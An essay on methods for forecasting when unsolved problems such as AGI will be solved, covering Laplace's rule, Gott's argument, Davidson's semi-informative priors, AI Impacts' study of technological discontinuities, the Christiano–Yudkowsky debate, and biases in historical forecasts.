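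It is hard to know how many pieces of a solution are missing. Yudkowsky argued that nobody is likely to understand which pieces of a puzzle are missing, and how hard each will be to get, until the puzzle is nearly complete. That seems too strong for mathematics, where Ribet's theorem showed that proving one other conjecture would prove Fermat's Last Theorem. It was also too strong for the chain reaction in 1942, because Fermi's team could list the impurities that were lowering the neutron multiplication factor, k, and estimate how much each one lowered it. But in both cases, researchers could count the remaining steps only because somebody had already found the general approach.

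Without such a route, people usually count the things existing methods can't do. The count can be too high if one idea supplies several abilities, or too low if new problems appear along the way, as they did with self-driving cars.

A forecaster who doesn't know how many insights are missing can average over the possibilities. Giving equal weight to one, two, three and four missing insights produces a 25% chance of success within five years, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the case in which only one is missing. So a researcher who thinks four are missing, but admits that it might be one, should put the chance well above the table's 2% for four.

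### Laplace's rule

If you know how many sides a die has, failing to roll a 1 doesn't change the chance of rolling one next time. But forecasters are like someone who doesn't know the number of sides, so they can learn from failures. Suppose the die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 1,000. After thirty rolls without a 1, the chance that it has 20 sides falls from 50% to 18%, and the chance of a 1 on the next roll falls from 2.6% to 1%. Unlike the fact that nobody knows how to solve a problem, this evidence depends on how long people have been trying.

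Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from its track record alone. His example was a person who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. Laplace treated every possible rate, from never to always, as equally likely in advance. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is then 1/(*n* + 2), as though there had been two extra tries at the start, one of which had succeeded. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* tries is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

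Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), applies this to AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, researchers had failed for 64 years by 2020. That gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 16 in 81 chance, or about 20%, by 2036.

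He then gives two reasons not to believe the result. First, the rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first try, so somebody using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving that year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The Dartmouth group was optimistic, but less so than this. Second, the result depends on how the forecaster divides up time. If each try lasts two years instead of one, the 91% becomes 83%, and if each lasts a month, it becomes 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) suggest a correction for this second problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*.

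Choosing what to compare AGI with is just as arbitrary. Counting years since 1956 treats AGI as one long project and gives a year when a few dozen people worked on it the same weight as a year when many thousands did. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* includes the objection that technology improves over time, so later tries should have a better chance than earlier ones. A forecaster can allow for the growing number of researchers by counting each researcher's year of work as a separate try. According to Davidson, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%.

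The rule also makes success certain if people keep trying forever, because it assigns no probability to the task being impossible. J. B. S. Haldane proposed a version in 1932 that avoids this.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimated how much longer something will last using only how long it has already lasted. If a person comes across it at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the second half, when less time remains than has passed. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave a 50% chance that it would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

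For an unsolved problem, the "thing" is the period during which nobody has solved it. By Gott's argument, if a problem has gone unsolved for *n* years, the chance that someone solves it within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*). Scott Alexander's use of Lindy's law for new AI paradigms gives the same odds. The formula is nearly the same as Laplace's and identical to Sevilla and Erdil's for an event that has never happened. Seventy years after Dartmouth, the formula gives AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within seventy.

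The formula needs a starting date, and there are several to choose from. Davidson considers 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, and 2000, when a brain's worth of computing first became affordable. The formula gives a five-year chance of 1.3% with the first date and 16% with the second. Gott's argument gives no reason to prefer either date.

It also assumes that the forecaster has no other information about how long such things last. Davidson's example is a building that has been standing for a month. We shouldn't expect it to last only one more month, because most buildings last much longer. The argument works best when something has already lasted far longer than anyone expected, so that those expectations no longer matter much.

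Growth in the field brings the estimated date much closer. One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online summary of Davidson's work, points out that the people who wonder when AGI will arrive are not spread evenly over the years. If their number grows exponentially until it arrives, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival. Davidson's preferred figure for the growth of AI research is 11% a year, which means a doubling every 6.6 years. At that rate, there is an even chance of AGI within 6.6 years, rather than seventy, and a 41% chance within five.

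This argument would have given roughly the same wait in any earlier year with the same growth rate, and it would have been wrong nearly every time. Its defenders can correctly reply that, if the growth continues until the end, half of the people who ever use the argument will live in the last doubling, and it will be right for them. But a forecaster in 2026 wants to know about 2026, and has no particular reason to assume they are typical of a group whose final size nobody knows.

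### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wanted a better method than Laplace's rule that still ignored any judgement about how close AI had come to AGI. He asked what a person should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and afterwards received only an annual report on how much research had been done and the news that AGI had not arrived.

Davidson's method has four inputs. The most important is the chance of success on the first try. The others are the date from which failures count, the definition of a try, and a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, which he calls "virtual successes" and usually sets at 1. With that setting, if the first try has a 1 in *N* chance of success, then after *n* failures the next try has a 1 in *N* + *n* chance. Laplace's rule is the case in which *N* is 2.

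For AGI he preferred an *N* of 300, with one try a year since 1956, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Sixty-four failures lower the annual chance only slightly, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. Someone who expected a project to take centuries should not be surprised by 64 years of failure, and learns little from it.

The 300 comes from comparisons with other problems, all of which Davidson calls fairly weak. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, in a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he assumes only a 25% chance of success in a century, which gives 1 in 300. He argues for an upper limit of 1 in 100 by considering ten transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If each had a better chance than that, we should expect implausibly many of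 them in a decade.

Davidson also used a study of mathematical conjectures by AI Impacts, which found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, somewhat lower than the 1 in 100 that Hisano and Sornette fitted. He thought the conjectures supplied the best data of all his comparisons but were the least relevant. Forecasters often have to choose between good data and relevant data. Conjectures are easy to count because each is a single, clearly stated problem, which also makes them unlike AGI.

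Davidson can account for growing effort by defining a try as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, instead of as a year. He assumes that ideas get harder to find as a field grows. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success instead, the newest and largest years would dominate. He takes 4.3% as a typical growth rate for a research field, which gives about four tries a year. AI research grew at 11%, which gives more than ten. This roughly doubles the chance, from 4% to 8%, rather than multiplying it by two and a half, because there have also been more failures. Counting 1% increases in the largest amount of computing used to train an AI system raises the chance further.

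| What counts as one try | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the three definitions, gave a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. AGI had not arrived by 2025, so his method now gives a central estimate of 4.6%, far below the probability that most people who followed AI closely gave by late 2026. The estimate fell during years in which AI improved faster than nearly anyone had forecast, because the method uses no information about what AI can do. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses and thought some readers would consider the missing information the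 most important of all.

He also tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. For an *N* of 300, the chance of AGI rises from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, so the extra requirements moved probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades. In a version where the steps had to come in order, the annual chance after fifty years was within a factor of about two of the simple model's. Neither model includes information about how many steps are left, and there might be only one. After decades of work, the need for many insights is therefore weak evidence that a goal is far off, unless we also know that several are still missing.

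Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI since 1956 did not justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who put it much lower had to rely on having expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The long failure was a better argument against confident predictions that AGI would come very soon.

### Using both kinds of evidence

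A forecaster can start from one of these methods and then adjust for what researchers say. Gott's formula, counted from 1956, gives a 6.7% chance of AGI within five years. With the same probabilities as before, that falls to 5.4% if the forecaster's acquaintances see no way to build AGI, and to 1.4% if the leading team sees none. Moving the starting date from 1650 to 2000 multiplies the chance by twelve, a larger change than either adjustment makes.

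These methods are a last resort. Davidson would not use his own where a measured quantity is rising steadily towards a known level, as with transistor counts, or where some obvious earlier step must come first. For example, we know there will not be a large civilisation on Mars next year, because the earlier steps have not happened. When such a step is missing, it makes more sense to forecast that step, and then the time from it to the goal.

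Davidson proposed testing his method on a list of things that people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century. He had not done this when he published, so his range of 1% to 18% depends on his choice of comparisons and has no record of successful forecasts to support it.

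## Whether the famous cases are typical

People expected success with powered flight, chess and the Riemann hypothesis far too soon at one time and far too late at another. The table compares nine problems.

| Problem | What the date depended on | Who expected it too early | Who expected it too late | When the date became forecastable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | A key (control), then engineering | Henson and Stringfellow, Maxim | Newcomb, Wilbur Wright in 1901 | 14 months before, to a few insiders |
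| Nuclear chain reaction | A key (fission), then a trend in k | Soddy, though he gave no date | Rutherford, Fermi in early 1939 | About a year before, to insiders |
| Fusion power | A trend with no known finishing level | Bhabha, Bishop, Rose | Nobody so far | Not yet |
| Chess | A trend towards a known level | Simon | Most specialists polled in 1989 | At least seven years before |
| Go | A trend that depended on new methods | No well-known example | Hut, Coulom | About five years before, roughly |
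| 2^√2 | A key | Nobody known | Hilbert | About a year before |
| Fermat's last theorem | A key | Nobody known | Nobody known (Hilbert and Washington were about right) | Five to eight years before |
| Riemann hypothesis | A key, and better AI | Hilbert | Tao, forecasters on Metaculus | Hardly at all, though the odds rose six weeks before |
| Human-level AI | Trends with no known finishing level, perhaps also keys | Simon, Minsky | Most forecasters of AI milestones since about 2024 | Still in dispute |

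The optimists mostly spoke early and the pessimists late, partly because a forecast made shortly before a success has little room to be too early. A forecast made two years before can name a date at most two years too early, but any number of years too late. One made sixty years before can be too early by up to sixty years. Wilbur Wright made his gloomy remark a little over two years before he flew, and Rémi Coulom estimated that Go programs needed another ten years about two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Anyone who collects the last discouraging remarks before each breakthrough will find many pessimists, however good experts are at forecasting in general.

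A single problem that was solved unexpectedly soon is enough to refute the idea that not knowing how to solve a problem proves the solution is far off. To find out how often this happens, we would need a fair sample of problems, and these nine aren't one, because they are problems that people already liked to argue about.

### Ten jumps in 38 trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years, dividing the new progress by the average yearly progress before it and then subtracting the years that had actually passed. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by about 0.41 degrees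 a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record by nearly 60 degrees, a jump of 140 years.

AI Impacts called a jump large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly broke an established trend. Ten events met both conditions. Most of the sizes below come from AI Impacts (2015), the project's main page, which the group updated until 2021.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
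|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 100 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
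| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Twenty had a jump of ten years or more if we include doubtful jumps.

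Those shares are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit. In a separate study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter conditions, as Sempere supposes, the share falls to 8%.

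Few of the ten events had to wait for a new idea. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor did. Physicists had thought that the leading theory, which dated from 1957, ruled out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. But Grace suspects that the Germans could have built something like the Paris Gun earlier, and that nobody had wanted a gun that fired so far and so inaccurately. Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, because he thought it was a good idea, and its holds were apparently never full. After the first telegraph cable failed, the second took another eight years, mainly because its promoter, Cyrus Field, had trouble finding support.

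The size of a jump also depends on what one measures. The first cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons packed thousands of times more energy into each kilogram than earlier explosives, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ships had been growing by a steady percentage. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

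A jump can be predictable. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so the distance it must cover determines how fast it must go. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aeroplane on the route in 1945 flew at 288. Anyone who watched rockets improve could have predicted that the first one with enough range would beat the speed record by a huge margin. Yet Vannevar Bush told the Senate that nobody knew how to build such a rocket. In 1941, Arthur Compton's committee made a good estimate of when the atomic bomb would be ready, although the bomb caused the largest jump in the table.

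Not every surprise shows up as a jump. The Wright brothers' flights of 1903 are not in the table, because their machine could not cross an ocean and flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that a fast liner reached by 1909. Aeroplanes broke the Atlantic record only once they could fly far enough, and by then they had been getting faster for sixteen years.

So the 32% is not the share of technologies whose arrival nobody could have predicted. The study is more informative about how well existing trends hold up. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% in a decade, which is reassuring for anyone extending a trend by ten years. But changes of pace were more common than jumps, and Grace found a fairly sharp one in 15 of the 38 trends. The land speed record, for example, had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, but soon after the first jet-propelled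 cars it was rising by 164 miles an hour each year. AI Impacts counts no jump of ten years' progress there when it measures against a straight line through all the records, but a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would soon have been badly wrong.

All 38 trends also had numbers to plot, so the study can't show how often an unsolved problem has a usable trend. Of the seven solved problems in the first table, three had a usable trend before they were solved: chess, Go to some extent, and the chain reaction in its last year. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests nobody should count on finding a trend or assume there isn't one.

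### Choosing the graph in advance

Paul Christiano thinks that important technologies usually arrive with warning. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* quotes his reasoning that, for most things people want to do, a slightly worse version is easier to work out. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will produce it first, so progress should show up before full success. For AI, Christiano predicts that the world economy, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a sudden change about a one-in-three chance.

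AI Impacts' results give this some support. Sixteen of its trends measured a feature that was not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and none had a jump of a hundred years. We should expect this if people work hardest on what matters most and have already made the easy improvements.

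Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this online in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that a crude version of a technology nearly always comes first, but denied that it must produce a crude version of the effect. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical and did nothing remarkable. With a multiplication factor of 0.999, about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations, but with 1.001 there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

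Christiano answered that people had to improve the Wright brothers' aeroplane a great deal before it mattered to anyone. In his view, big jumps happen where few people are working, as with Go before DeepMind, and become rarer as money and researchers arrive. He expected AI to attract enormous investment well before it became powerful enough to transform the world. Yudkowsky thought breakthroughs often come from the edge of a crowded field, as in 1903, when plenty of people were spending money on transport but very little of it went to gliders in North Carolina.

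They were partly talking about different dates. Christiano's argument is about when a technology starts to have large effects, and it works well for aeroplanes, which took sixteen years to get from Kitty Hawk to a non-stop Atlantic crossing. It is much less useful for predicting when the first machine will fly, and hardly useful at all for a mathematical proof, which has no crude version that almost works.

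Yudkowsky also objected that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look gradual to anyone at the time. If so, smooth graphs of past inventions don't show that a forecaster could have used those trends to predict them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what one old graph had predicted. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion operations a second. Extending the trend in computing, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI in about 2010. Christiano read it as a forecast for about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the better forecasters of his time. Computing had improved much as Moravec expected, but the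 graph did not show whether human-level AI would arrive when a supercomputer reached the required speed or when a personal computer did.

They disagreed about Go as well. Christiano pointed out that his graph of Go programs' steady improvement dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But during the conversation, his estimate of how far DeepMind's later, self-taught program was ahead of that trend rose from about five or six years to about ten. Yudkowsky later asked whether Christiano had said beforehand that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano did not claim that he had, and said he would search his old online comments for mentions of Go. Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen AlphaGo's success himself. Superforecasters had given it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he had seen no reason to disagree.

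The board games support Christiano's side on the question of hindsight, because Ray Kurzweil and Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the ratings before the machines won. Flight and fusion support Yudkowsky's, because a graph of engine power would have put the first aeroplane in the mid-1890s, and nobody could tell from the triple product when a fusion plant would come. So it seems possible to pick the right trend beforehand when people already agree on what counts as success and can measure how far away they are from it. Otherwise, a forecaster will probably have several plausible graphs and no good way to choose between them.

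Rohin Shah, who also took part in the conversations, thought the new physics behind nuclear weapons was a reason to expect a jump, even before anyone could calculate how large the jump would be. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, he saw no comparable reason in AI and suggested that the chance of a jump there might be as low as 5%.

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything, but they had trouble finding a subject because both predicted the next few years by extending existing trends. In November 2021 they did disagree about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI won one in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one. But both had thought it unlikely, and the result is weak evidence about how technology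 develops in general.

### Keeping score

Once companies are making and selling a technology, its cost is often fairly predictable. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested how well six formulas predicted the later costs of 62 technologies from their earlier costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever produced doubles. Assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, as in Moore's Law, worked nearly as well, mainly because production also tends to grow by a steady percentage.

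Farmer and François Lafond worked out in 2016 how large the errors in such forecasts should be, and checked the answer against 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a cost falls at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year whose effect is permanent. In the simplest version of this model, the typical error after *t* years is K√(*t* + *t*²/*m*), where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and *m* is the number of years of past data. The *t* term comes from future shocks, and the *t*²/*m* term comes from not knowing the true average rate, which matters more the further ahead one looks.

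If a product gets 10% cheaper each year, with yearly shocks of about 10%, and there are twenty years of data, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is 0.1 × √15, or about 0.39. This means the forecast cost is off by a factor of about 1.5. A forecast of when the cost will fall to a certain level is typically about four years early or late, which is good enough for many plans. But both databases cover only things that people already knew how to make, so they don't help anyone predict a first success.

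Richard Albright's 2002 study is more relevant to first successes. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had experts judge the list, and they found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with under half in the other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the components used in computers and communications, which kept getting cheaper and better.

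Kahn and Wiener published their list of expected innovations in advance, so nobody could leave out the failures afterwards. That makes it a much fairer sample than a collection of anecdotes. But it mostly tests optimistic forecasts, because they didn't list innovations they thought impossible.

*What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reports that extending quantitative trends typically gave more accurate technology forecasts than expert judgement or any other method. The finding comes from a 2012 review by Mullins, the most thorough review of old technology forecasts that Muehlhauser knew of. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of problems, because forecasters can extend a trend only where one exists and are more likely to rely on expert opinion when nobody knows what to measure. The finding is a good reason to use a trend if there is one, but it doesn't show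 that experts would have forecast powered flight more accurately by extending a trend.

Muehlhauser gave very little weight to trends in computer hardware when estimating when human-level AI will arrive, partly because estimates of how much computing the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude. In 2019 he reviewed the evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found too little of it was good to say how accurate such forecasts usually are. Most old forecasts were too vague to score, and few included probabilities.

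### Which forecasts people remember

In October 2015 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that AI able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person would not arrive within ten years. It hadn't arrived by October 2025, so the forecast was right, but people don't usually quote forecasts like this.

This sort of forgetting can greatly distort the record. Suppose experts say of a hundred problems that a solution is decades away, and they are right in ninety cases. If people retell nine in ten of the mistakes but only one in twenty of the correct forecasts, they will retell about 13 or 14 stories, and the experts will be wrong in two-thirds of them. A reader who knew only those stories would wrongly conclude that experts were usually too pessimistic.

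Technologies that never worked leave few stories, and the people who rightly doubted them are likely to be forgotten along with the inventors. This makes sceptics seem wrong more often than they were, and makes unsolved problems seem more likely to be close to being solved.

Published forecasts have the opposite bias and make experts look too hopeful. AI Impacts expects people to publish early dates for human-level AI more often than late ones, and finds that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements do. People who expect success soon are also more likely to enter the field, and AI Impacts thinks this can shift experts' estimates by decades. These biases probably make early AI researchers look too hopeful, while relying on famous quotations probably makes Simon Newcomb's generation look too gloomy.

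It is unclear how to combine these biases into one correction, because nobody knows how strong each one is. The number of forecasts can also be misleading. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in one large collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of these people had probably read the same arguments.

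Muehlhauser also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems unreasonable without a clear path and a later one seems overconfident. In the collected AI forecasts, the median date had moved later by about a year for every year that passed. If Muehlhauser is right, many of the dates in these collections, early or late, reflect little more than the forecaster's ignorance.
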